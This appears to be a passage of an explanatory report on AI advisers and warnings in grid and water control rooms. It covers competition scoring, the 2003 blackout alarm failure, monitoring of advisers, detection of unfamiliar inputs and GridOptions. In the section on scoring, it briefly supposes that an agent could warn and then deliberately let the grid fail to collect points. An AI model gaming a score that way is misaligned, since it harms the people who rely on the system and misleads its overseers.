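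*Selective prediction* is closer to control-room advice, because the AI withholds doubtful predictions and the person always decides. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it on 259 clinicians treating simulated patients with breathing failure. On cases where the AI was usually wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% when they saw its predictions. Hiding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy. But when clinicians saw a notice that the AI was leaving a decision to them, they failed to give needed treatments more often than when they worked without AI.

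In contrast, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, found that people became more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. The effect of withholding advice evidently depends on the task and the message, so a utility can't take the warning rule's h from records made before it installed the adviser. It has to measure how often operators catch problems while the adviser is running but silent.

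## A grid experiment with a limited number of warnings

An *attention budget* gives an AI system a fixed allowance of interruptions and lets it choose when to use them, whereas an expected-cost calculation assigns a cost to each interruption. In 2021 the French grid company RTE and its research partners tested attention budgets in a public competition on a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and results. The 100 participants built *agents*, programs that run the grid and can warn an operator when they are likely to fail.

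These agents carried out their own actions in the simulation, so they are not quite advisory systems. In a control room, the same agent would recommend an action and the operator would decide. A warning would then mean that the agent's recommendations may soon stop working, which is useful to an operator used to accepting them.

### The simulated grid

The grid was about a third of a standard test network with 118 substations. Agents ran it for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. They could switch lines, rearrange a substation or change the output of power stations. There were more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. Agents could simulate an action's immediate effect but did not know future demand. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. A week ended in failure as soon as any customer lost supply.

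A separate program made the weeks harder by disconnecting lines at random times, about once a day, for two to eight hours. It picked one line at a time from a list of ten and favoured heavily loaded ones. Every agent faced outages at the same times and for the same durations, but not always on the same lines, so the ranking depended partly on luck.

Nobody acted on the warnings, so no response could prevent a predicted failure, and the researchers could check every warning against what happened next.

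### The budget and the score

The budget follows three rules:

- Each warning costs 1 unit.
- The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3.
- An agent with less than 1 unit cannot send a warning.

An agent with a full budget can therefore send three warnings in a row, but then has to wait 16 hours for the next. This limit is tight, because 1.5 warnings a day would add about 1% to the load of an operator who already receives EEMUA's recommended maximum of 144 alarms a day.

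Each warning also had to name one of three areas of the grid. The ideal warning came 35 minutes before the failure, so that an operator had time to study the problem. Warnings less than 10 minutes ahead came too late for that, and the organisers did not count warnings more than an hour ahead because they considered them too unselective.

For each week, an agent received a warning score:

- 100 if the grid survived, regardless of any warnings
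- up to 100 if the grid failed after a valid warning, depending on the time and the area
- −200 if the grid failed without a valid warning

A false warning didn't lower this score. It only used up budget, so without the budget an agent could have warned at every step.

The results fit this formula for a valid warning, where d is the number of minutes between the warning and the ideal time:

score = 100 × (1 − (d/25)²) × area factor

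The area factor is 1 if the warning identifies the right area and two-thirds otherwise. In one December week, the winning agent sent a warning 45 minutes before the failure but did not identify the right area. The warning was 10 minutes from the ideal time, so it scored 100 × (1 − 0.16) × 2/3 = 56, which matches the published result.

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the square and would give 40. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) repeat this formula in the journal version. But all nine valid warnings in the results fit the squared version, as does the code of Grid2Op, the competition's simulator. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* squares the distance from the ideal time, although this general version halves the score for a wrong area instead of taking off a third.

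Squaring reduces the penalty for small timing errors. A warning five minutes from the ideal time loses 4% of its score, compared with 20% under the printed formula. But the score drops abruptly at the edges of the window. A warning sent 15 minutes before the failure earns 36 points if the area is right, while one sent 10 minutes before counts as no warning and earns −200.

The final score gave 30% weight to warnings and 70% to operating cost, which included the cost of blackouts. Counting blackouts matters because a failure with a perfect warning earned the same 100 warning points as survival. An agent could in theory have issued a warning and then deliberately let the grid fail, but Marot and colleagues saw no sign of this.

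### How the two best agents performed

| | Winner (Xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating-cost score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Warning score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget to warn | 1.5% | 10% |

Both agents survived the same number of weeks. The winner led by ten points, about six of which came from its better warning score. It also sent fewer warnings.

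Each agent gave a warning before every one of its failures. In the seven failures without a valid warning, six warnings came too late, 10 minutes before the failure, and one came too early, 75 minutes before. The late warnings often followed an outage that brought the grid down almost at once. If an overloaded line disconnects after 15 minutes, an agent that waits for the outage before warning has little chance of giving an operator enough time.

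The agents were worse at locating the trouble. Only one of the nine valid warnings earned the full area factor, whereas guessing among three areas would have been right about three times. Taking a third off the score seems lenient, since an operator who starts in the wrong part of the grid could lose much of the 35 minutes.

Most of the warnings also weren't followed by a failure, so a strict limit on the number of warnings evidently doesn't make them accurate. At the daily rates in the table, the winner sent roughly 80 warnings during the test and caught five failures, or about one for every 17 warnings. The runner-up sent about 105 and caught four, or about one for every 26. Some of the other warnings may have marked near-failures that an operator would have wanted to know about, but people in laboratory experiments ignore many warnings at these rates.

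The winner used its budget better, probably because it planned ahead. A neural network predicted how actions would change the load on each line, and the agent searched for the best sequence of up to four actions, covering 20 minutes. The agent simulated the most promising sequences and warned about an overload only if none of them would relieve it. The runner-up chose one action at a time from a list of effective ones. Its warnings came partly from rules about overloads and disconnected lines, and partly from a trained model that estimated whether a warning was appropriate. It reacted to overloads quickly and ran short of budget more often.

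In one week in January, for example, the runner-up sent its last warning too early on the evening of the third day, ran out of budget, made a long series of switching actions and failed. The winner got through that evening with four actions. It failed about an hour and a half before the end of the week, and had enough budget left to send a valid warning 20 minutes beforehand.

Good timing was partly luck, though. In two other weeks, both agents sent their last warning close to the ideal time and then had no budget left. Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have sent another if they could, so the timing is weak evidence that the agents foresaw the failure.

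### Why simple rules worked better for an agent that did nothing

Marot and colleagues then tested simple warning rules on two other agents, using 24 month-long scenarios. One agent never acted, while the other, more capable agent simulated many actions to find a good one. Neither agent completed any of the scenarios, so there were 24 failures to warn about for each.

The first rule warns when one line is out and another is overloaded. The second also simulates the loss of each line that the outage program might disconnect, and warns if a loss would cause a large enough overload.

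| Valid warnings | Agent that does nothing | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Second rule | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

If an agent does nothing, an overload during an outage almost always leads to failure, so a rule that detects overloads also predicts failures. A capable agent fixes many of the same overloads, but the rule doesn't distinguish those from the ones the agent can't fix. It therefore uses warnings on problems that the agent goes on to solve, and may have none left for a problem that the agent can't solve. The failures that remain are also more complicated. The second rule has more time because it simulates outages in advance, but it still doesn't account for what the capable agent would do next.

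*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 40,000 simulated failures on the full 118-substation grid by type and found a similar difference. Disconnected lines characterised 56% of the failures of an agent that did nothing, while two more capable agents mostly failed in other ways. A utility that improves its adviser's recommendations should therefore also retest its warnings, because the old rules may fit failures that no longer happen.

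### An assumption about attention

The competition's main limitation is that no human took part. It tested whether agents could ration their warnings, but not whether rationing helps operators. It also can't show whether a person with 35 minutes' notice would have found a remedy the agent missed.

The budget itself is an assumption about how attention works. Marot and colleagues argue that a relevant warning should strengthen an operator's trust and an irrelevant one should weaken it, but the simulation deducts 1 unit for either. It deducts the same amount on a quiet night as in a storm, whether the warning takes ten seconds to check or half an hour. The recovery rate of 1.5 units a day and the cap of 3 did not come from measurements of operators either. An agent tuned to those numbers could warn too rarely in one control room and too often in another.

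A hard limit would also be dangerous in service, because an agent that has used up its budget has to stay silent even if it predicts a blackout with certainty. In a simulator, the limit trains the agent to warn sparingly without putting anyone at risk. A utility could also use a budget to train and compare advisers, but it should exempt the most serious warnings.

### The 2023 version

Agents in the 2021 competition had to predict when a failure would happen, even though many failures began with a random outage. The 2023 edition, which RTE organised with the Île-de-France region, removed most of this guesswork. An agent now warned that if a particular line went out, the agent might not keep the grid running for the next hour. This resembles the N-1 rule, except that it concerns what the agent could handle after the outage.

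RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default points that developers could use to train an agent:

| What happens in the hour after an outage | Agent had warned about the line | Agent had not warned |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| The grid blacks out | +2 | −10 |

With these points, if q is the chance of a blackout after the outage, warning earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 points on average, and silence earns (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q. Warning is better when q is above 1/7, or about 14%. The general rule for warnings makes the same kind of comparison, but uses estimated losses instead of fixed points.

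Unlike the 2021 version, this reward deducts points directly for false warnings and has no attention budget. But the agent gains or loses points only when an outage occurs, so a warning about a line that stays in service carries no penalty. An agent could keep warnings active on many lines for days. Operators would probably find such warnings more useful as a list they can consult than as a series of interruptions.

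The final ranking used a separate warning score. RTE (2023) gave it 25% of the total, with 60% for operating cost and 15% for using renewable power. The company Artelys, which came first, published the top three results in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024):

| | Total | Operating cost | Renewables | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
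| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys won because its lead over the runner-up on warnings was worth about three points of the total score, more than the two points it lost on operating cost and renewables. Two agents can evidently run a grid about equally well and still differ in how well they anticipate their own failures. The scores don't show how many warnings were false, and they can't be compared with the 2021 scores because the scoring method changed. No operators took part in this version either.

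### AI4REALNET's warning function

AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs until March 2027 and includes RTE and the grid company TenneT, has turned the idea into reusable software, an open-source package for power grids called AINETUS. Bessa's *AINETUS* gives planned release dates of March and September 2026, with a final release in March 2027. LF Energy, the foundation that hosts the software, lists it at the "sandbox" stage on its *AINETUS* page and names smart alarm management only as a future use. The warning function therefore concerns the AI agent's reliability and does not reduce an operator's existing alarms.

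AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure* describes how the function works on the 2021 competition's grid. Software forecasts demand and generation an hour ahead and calculates how power would flow. A second program then predicts whether the agent would fail if a given critical line went out. The developers trained it on simulated outages, where they could see whether the grid was still stable an hour later.

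The prediction also uses two measures of uncertainty. One estimates how far demand and generation might depart from the forecast. The other estimates how unfamiliar the current state of the grid is to the agent. To get the second, a neural network that imitates the agent gives each possible action a number reflecting the evidence for it:

unfamiliarity = number of possible actions / sum of the evidence numbers

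With 100 possible actions, the result is 1 if the evidence numbers add up to 100, and 0.1 if they add up to 1,000.

Operators can't easily check a prediction like this, so two language models convert it into explicit rules. One writes a rule for each line, and the other criticises it for false warnings and misses. For one line, the rule predicts failure if the most heavily loaded line on the grid is already at 82% of its limit. It also predicts failure at a forecast loading of only 66% if unfamiliarity is at least 0.77 and forecast demand is at most 643 megawatts. An operator can check the first condition at a glance, and can read the second but can't tell from it why low demand should be dangerous.

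The translation into English also needs checking. In one of AINETUS's examples, the rule in the code requires unfamiliarity to be at least 0.79, but the sentence for the operator gives it as *at most* 0.79. This may be a documentation error, but an operator who relied on that sentence would look for the opposite of what the software had detected.

In a live test mode, the software simulates the outage whenever a rule predicts failure and shows a warning only if the simulation also ends in failure. This should remove many false warnings, but it can't catch failures that the rule misses. AINETUS reports no accuracy figures for this function.

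The project's other failure predictor does have published results. Hassouna's *Deliverable D2.4* provides the code, which comes from the study by Lehna and colleagues. The predictor classifies the state of the grid as safe or as 5, 15 or 25 minutes from failure. A warning five minutes ahead would be too late to count by the standards of the 2021 competition.

The best model correctly classified 87% of cases as survival or failure, but half the cases in the data were failures. If it were right 87% of the time for both kinds of case, and only one moment in 100 came shortly before a failure, about 6% of its warnings would be correct. The real figure could be higher, because Lehna and colleagues chose safe cases in which lines were heavily loaded, and these are harder to tell from failures than an ordinary quiet hour is.

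## What silence tells the operator

The winning agent in the 2021 grid competition sent fewer than one warning a day. An operator working with such a system would receive no messages from it for almost all of every shift, and would have to decide how much to trust its silence. An empty message panel can have at least five causes.

| Why the system is silent | Example | What the operator can conclude |
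|---|---|---|
| It checked and found nothing | Flow and pressure in the north district match the forecast | A burst is very unlikely |
| It found something below its warning threshold | It estimates a 0.8% chance of a burst | A burst is unlikely, but likelier than usual |
| It is holding a message until the operator is less busy | A pump will need attention by tonight | There is a problem that can wait |
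| It can't judge the situation | The district's pressure sensor has failed | Nothing |
| It isn't running | The server has crashed | Nothing |

The operator can reasonably rely on the adviser in the first case. In the last two, the operator should go back to monitoring the district as if the adviser didn't exist, but the panel looks the same in every case.

### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, fifty million people in eight American states and parts of Canada lost power, according to CBS News' *Anatomy Of A Blackout*. The trouble began on the grid of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, whose operators had unknowingly been working without alarms for almost an hour and a half.

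The alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. Most of the control system still worked. It collected valid measurements and sent them to neighbouring companies, so FirstEnergy's operators could have searched their displays by hand if they had known they needed to.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about a line that has tripped and reconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
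| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over the software in its stalled state |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too; automatic pages reach the IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The first of three 345-kilovolt lines goes out of service |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server; its diagnostics look normal, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again to confirm the earlier trip; the operator replies that there have been no alarms and so sees no problem |
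| 15:32 | The second line goes out |
| 15:41 | The third line goes out |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | A fourth line trips, and the blackout begins to spread far beyond Ohio |

The first three lines hit trees that had grown too tall. Each was carrying less than its emergency rating, which is the load it may carry for a limited time, but the third had been at about 120% of its normal rating for around ten minutes.

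In the 15:19 call, AEP had evidence from equipment on the line, but FirstEnergy's operator gave more weight to the absence of alarms. Investigators later calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have averted the wider blackout. No operator would do that without knowing that the other lines were out.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. That seems right, because the alarm software had failed before, nothing monitored it, and the IT staff had known about the server failures for most of an hour before anyone in the control room mentioned the alarms to them. Even with working alarms, the trees would still have been untrimmed, and nobody can know whether the operators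 would have acted in time.

A second tool gave false comfort that afternoon. Midwest ISO, which oversaw reliability across the region, had software that predicted overloads on important lines. The software was running, but its model still showed the first lost line in service, so it predicted no overload if the second line failed. When that line did fail, an overload appeared at once.

### How much an unannounced outage matters

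If one check in 100 has a real problem, there are 1,000 problems in 100,000 checks. The detector that catches 95% of problems and gives a false warning in 2% of normal cases misses 50 of these problems and is also silent in 97,020 normal checks. The chance of a problem when the detector is silent is therefore 50 in 97,070, or about 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% base rate.

Now suppose the system is down for 5% of the time, at random, and nobody notices. It misses all of the 50 problems that fall within the outages and about 48 of the other 950. The chance of a problem during silence roughly doubles, to 0.10%. In general, if u is the share of problems that occur while the system is down and H is its hit rate when running,

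share of problems missed = u + (1 − u)(1 − H)

Downtime matters more for a better detector. If a detector catches 99% of events while it is running, 5% downtime raises its misses from 10 to about 60 per 1,000 events.

Random outages are the most favorable assumption. A storm that brings down power lines can also cut the communication links that feed the adviser, and a surge of data can overwhelm its software. If the system is down during 30% of problems but only 5% of normal checks, it misses 335 problems, and the chance of a problem during silence is 0.34%, nearly seven times the original figure. Total downtime is still 5.25%, so a yearly availability figure would hardly change. Utilities should measure availability during incidents separately.

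An announced outage leaves the operator facing the full 1% risk too. But the operator knows it and can start checking the screens.

### Checking that the system works

NERC now requires reliability coordinators, the role Midwest ISO held in 2003, to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains the same requirement for grid companies and suggests a "heartbeat" monitor. In a typical design, the alarm software sends a signal every few seconds, and a second program alerts the operator when the signals stop. The second program must keep running when the first fails. These rules concern alarm processors, but an AI adviser needs the same protection.

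A heartbeat can continue while the adviser does nothing useful, as FirstEnergy's restarted server shows. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes several later losses of grid data, including one in which the secure link between control centres was active but carried no data. In June, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced another lesson, on switching to a backup SCADA system.

The running indicator should therefore show when the adviser last finished its work and how old its data were, for example "Last full check 14:32:10, data from 14:32:05". It should also turn grey by itself unless a new time arrives, because a plain green light stays green on a frozen screen.

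Test events check the whole chain, from incoming readings to outgoing warnings. Every 15 minutes, for example, software could feed the adviser invented readings for a burst and confirm that it issues a warning. Test warnings need a separate channel to a checking program so that they never mix with live advice. At FirstEnergy, such a test would have exposed the frozen alarms by about 14:30, more than half an hour before the first of the three lines went out.

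A test detects only the kinds of failure it simulates. Certrec's *Summary of NERC Penalties* reports that at SPP, a grid operator in the central United States, a checking program corrupted a database and switched off alarms for some 345- and 500-kilovolt equipment from January 2016 to May 2017. A heartbeat signal would have looked healthy throughout, and so would a test that always used the same line. Rotating the test through 500 lines, one every 15 minutes, would take just over five days, which is slow but much shorter than 16 months.

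### Showing what the system covers

A coverage display shows the operator which places and problems the adviser is checking. For a water company, it might be a map showing that the adviser is checking the north district for bursts but not for water quality. For a grid, it could list the line failures included in the latest simulation.

The display starts from a written definition of the conditions the system is built for, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a system can still be unreliable inside that domain, where it had too little training data or learned the wrong thing. A district whose two years of records include no winter burst should not get the same colour as one with thirty bursts on record.

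Coverage also changes when data go missing. NERC's rationale lists four signs of doubtful data: a value is outside its permitted range, hasn't updated in time, was entered by hand, or is otherwise suspect. It suggests colour codes or flags to show operators the quality of the data. An adviser needs to carry those flags through to its output. Some forecasting software fills a gap with the last reading or a typical value, and since the substitute is normal, the forecast will probably be normal too. Similarly, the pens on FirstEnergy's paper charts kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

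None of these checks catches a value that is fresh, plausible and wrong, like the valve position at Milford Haven.

A log can record each message the adviser holds back, with the time, the estimated risk, the reason for waiting and the latest moment at which the message must go out. A small counter, such as "2 held", then shows whether the adviser is silent because the plant is quiet or because the operator is busy. The visible log shouldn't include every estimate below the warning threshold, because an adviser that checks 50 districts every five minutes makes 14,400 estimates a day, nearly all of them uninteresting. It might start at half the threshold, and engineers can keep the rest for later investigation.

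### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Readings can also be fresh and accurate but unlike anything in the training data. NERC asks for warnings when an AI system's inputs don't match that data. Software can detect the mismatch in three common ways.

One is to measure the distance between the current inputs and the training examples, allowing for the way readings normally move together. For two readings x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with a correlation of ρ, the distance d is given by

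d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose water demand rises with temperature and the correlation is 0.9. When both are one standard deviation above average, d is 1.0. When demand is one standard deviation above average and temperature is one below, d is 4.5, although neither reading is unusual by itself. Neural networks usually apply the same idea to *features*, the internal numbers they compute from their inputs.

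The second way treats low confidence, or disagreement among several models, as a sign of unfamiliar input. The third trains a model to estimate how likely each input would be in the training data.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that all three measure something other than unfamiliarity. A program trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat, because it learned only the features that separate the two animals. Similarly, a program trained on bursts and hot evenings could confidently classify a fire crew drawing from hydrants as a hot evening. *CORE* (2026) calls such confident errors a blind spot of methods based on the model's output.

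Confidence-based methods miss many unfamiliar inputs, at least for images. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, and these methods missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Comparing several models doesn't reliably help, since more training data makes them agree more, even on inputs unlike their training data. Models that estimated probabilities better were sometimes worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

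Detection worked much better on simulated power data in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026), which used a local grid with solar panels, batteries and diesel generators. Standard detectors separated unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones with about 6% false flags, and Zhang's own method did about as well.

But the standard scores hardly showed which unfamiliar conditions would do harm. They correlated with the extra violations of grid limits at only 0.04 to 0.11. Zhang's score, which compares several models' predictions of how an action will turn out, reached 0.46. That is useful but far from precise. When Zhang used the score to hand control to a conventional method, a setting meant to miss 10% of critical cases triggered the handover in 76% of test episodes. A setting that allowed 20% misses triggered it in 62%. An adviser that withdrew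 that often would be of little use, although the tests probably contained far more abnormal conditions than an ordinary week.

A model is not necessarily wrong when a case is unfamiliar. In the data behind *GENCO* (2026), a neural network that calculates power flows, only about one line or transformer in 14,000 was overloaded, yet the network stayed accurate on the overloads. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) reports lower accuracy on a 500-node grid that was absent from training, and training on several smaller grids did not close the gap.

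That second study scored its models on power balance, a measure that could also work in a control room. The power arriving at each node of a grid must equal the power leaving it or consumed there. If a model's predicted voltages and flows break this rule, the prediction is wrong, even if the inputs look familiar. The check needs no training data. It complements the other methods because a prediction based on a wrong demand forecast can still pass.

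### When a status message should interrupt

Status messages can also overload operators. If a water company has 200 sensors and each drops out once every two days, a notice for each dropout would add 100 messages a day, when EEMUA recommends a maximum of 144. One broken communication link could trigger all 200 notices at once. An adviser that checks for unfamiliar inputs every five minutes, with a 6% false-flag rate, would add about 17 false flags on a normal day.

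Most losses of sensor coverage belong on a passive display that groups sensors by district and changes colour without a sound. But operators can overlook a passive display, as they did FirstEnergy's flat charts, especially when they are busy. A loss of coverage should therefore interrupt the operator when knowing about it would change what they do.

The rule for warnings can also determine when an outage of the adviser justifies interrupting the operator. Suppose the adviser will be down for an hour in which there is a 2% chance of a problem that would do 1,000 units of harm. Operators who know about the outage avert 60% of such problems, and those who take the silence as good news avert 40%. Telling them prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 4 units of harm, just above the 3 units of attention it takes on a quiet night. Announcing a one-minute outage would prevent less than 0.1 units,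 so it can be left to the display. In a storm, with a 10% chance of a problem, announcing the hour's outage prevents an expected 20 units of harm, enough to justify interrupting even a busy operator, which takes 15 units of attention.

The wording of a notice also matters. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians may have undertreated patients because they took the notice that the AI was leaving the decision to them as a sign that nothing was wrong. A control room operator could misread "No prediction available" in the same way. "Burst detection off in the north district since 13:10; check pressure by hand" is harder to misread.

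## One recommendation, several options, or an answer on request

An adviser that detects a burst main can tell the operator to close valve 12. It can also list three valves with the reasons for and against closing each, or wait until the operator asks how to isolate the burst. All three can use the same forecast, but they leave different amounts of work to the operator and expose different mistakes.

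### What the operator has to check

| Form of advice | What the operator has to check | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| One action to accept or reject | Whether the diagnosis and the action are right | A better action that isn't on the screen |
| Several options with evidence | Whether the evidence is right and how the options compare | An option missing from the list |
| An answer on request | Whether the software understood the question and answered it correctly | A problem nobody asked about |

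A single recommendation is the quickest to check. But if the aid recommends only valve 12 and the operator knows that a crew is digging next to it, the operator has to start again. With a list, the operator can move on to the next valve, but the list takes longer to check. If checking one option takes four minutes, checking five takes 20.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues for the second form, called *evaluative AI*. The software gives evidence for and against each option, including options the user puts forward, and doesn't recommend one. An ordinary explanation of a recommendation gives only the evidence for it. In Miller's example, a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses. The software narrows them to three, and the doctor chooses one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support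 that diagnosis, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it.

The second half matters because people fixate on their first idea. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. For the burst main, such evidence might be that pressure just upstream of valve 12 has hardly fallen.

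Miller recommends this approach for decisions that are important, fairly rare and not urgent. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence is unlikely to be less work than reading a recommendation.

### Experiments with evidence instead of recommendations

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea on 375 people in Germany and found the first weakness. Participants estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The error score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so always answering 50% would score 0.25.

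| Help given | Error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, but all three groups with evidence took longer by a statistically clear margin. In the last group, which was closest to Miller's proposal, only 63% of people opened the evidence for every stranger. People in that group mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics when asked afterwards how they had decided, compared with 3.1 among those who had no AI. The evidence seems to have replaced some of their own thinking, much as a recommendation would.

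By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz summarises, evidence improved decisions about house prices without slowing people down. The software in that experiment showed some evidence by default, and the task was simpler, with six features instead of 20.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with or without recommendations. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

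But recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before they said yes. In signal detection theory, the measure of this is the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher c means a person demands more evidence. Without AI, c was 1.16. It was 0.34 lower when people saw a recommendation with an explanation, the largest shift in the experiment. For someone with a d′ of 1, that shift would raise correct acceptances from 25% to 37% and wrong ones from 5% to 9%. Showing people evidence alone caused no clear shift.

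People started out very reluctant to say yes, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller treat this shift as a bias, but whether it is good or bad depends on the decision. It would help an operator who is too slow to suspect a burst, but it would worsen the decisions of one who is already too quick to close the valve that feeds a hospital.

Both studies used members of the public. Kornowicz paid participants a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates, but a wrong answer did no other harm. The two experiments are good evidence that listing pros and cons doesn't by itself improve decisions. They are much weaker evidence about grid operators, who know their substations and have an evening to plan.

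### How GridOptions works

GridOptions, which the Dutch grid company TenneT uses to plan for congestion, offers operators several options. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid. This version works with busbar couplers, the switches that split a substation's busbars when they open.

1. On the evening before, the software takes the forecast of generation and demand for the next day.
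2. For each time step, it calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the nine substations, both in normal operation and after the loss of any one element. It uses a fast approximation and allows at most three open couplers.
3. It discards arrangements that would overload something and favours those that stay safe for many hours.
4. It joins the remaining arrangements into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost that combines line loading, the number of times operators have to switch, and the number of open couplers. The software varies the weights at random, so that different plans come out cheapest.
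5. It groups plans that use the same substations and keeps 20 to 30 that differ from each other.
6. It recalculates these with the full simulator that TenneT uses in daily operation.
7. The operator compares the plans in a table, looks into the promising ones and chooses.

In this invented example, the percentages are the highest line loading after any single outage:

| Plan | Highest loading | Times operators switch | Couplers open |
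|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grid as it is | 118% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 91% | 4 | 3 |
| C | 97% | 4 | 3 |

Plan C is worse than B, which involves the same switching and leaves more margin. The choice between A and B is a matter of judgement. An operator who trusts the forecast would probably take A, and one who expects more wind than forecast would probably take B. The operator may also know something the software doesn't, for example that a switch used in plan B has been sticking.

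*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking one plan into 20 steps. In the first ten, the operator opens the tool and finds out which lines would overload and by how much. In the other ten, the operator picks a plan, goes through its line loadings in the same way, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move. For each further plan, the operator has to go through the loading tables again.

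TenneT therefore limited the choice in the first deployment. A full search took too long to run every evening, and new plans each day risked overloading the operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before using it. Engineers instead ran the search on past days, discussed the results with operators and drew up a shortlist, to be updated perhaps once a month. Each evening the software tests only that shortlist against the new forecast. Operators get less variety but compare plans they already know, which seems a good trade.

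Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading on congested lines by 10 to 20%. This figure is based on calculated flows from the first period of use, so it shows what the plans could do but doesn't measure how much congestion operators avoided by using them.

The tool looks 24 hours ahead and has eight users, all senior operators. In October, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) still described it as at an early stage of development. That is typical of the field. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, reports that 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States are using partly developed tools of this kind, but describes the tools' role in control rooms as limited.

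TenneT's researchers call GridOptions a form of evaluative AI, which is only partly accurate. Operators can see the drawbacks of each plan, but they choose from ready-made plans and can't enter their own for the software to evaluate.

### Options missing from the list

An operator can compare the plans on the screen but cannot see a better one that the search missed. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, measured this for one common type of search, an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best plans. On a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, the algorithm missed plans that would have removed every calculated overload with little switching.

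Their own method finds every worthwhile trade-off within set limits. It relies on operators wanting to switch only a few times a day. Choosing one of 100 arrangements for each of 24 hours gives 10⁴⁸ possible plans. But there are only 277 ways to divide the day into at most three blocks, and the software can look for the best arrangement in each block separately. The calculation took under three minutes, not counting the time spent working out the flows beforehand.

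The word "every" has limits here too, because the method treats the forecast as certain and uses the fast approximation. A plan with no overloads may therefore still have voltage problems. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare the method with GridOptions.

A list can also contain plans that no operator would use. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid arrangements to operators, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into rules for the software. This takes little effort and shortens the list, and the operators' reasons are probably more useful than any rating of the tool. A utility should review such rules from time to time, or it may exclude good plans because they were once unfamiliar.

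### Different advice at different times

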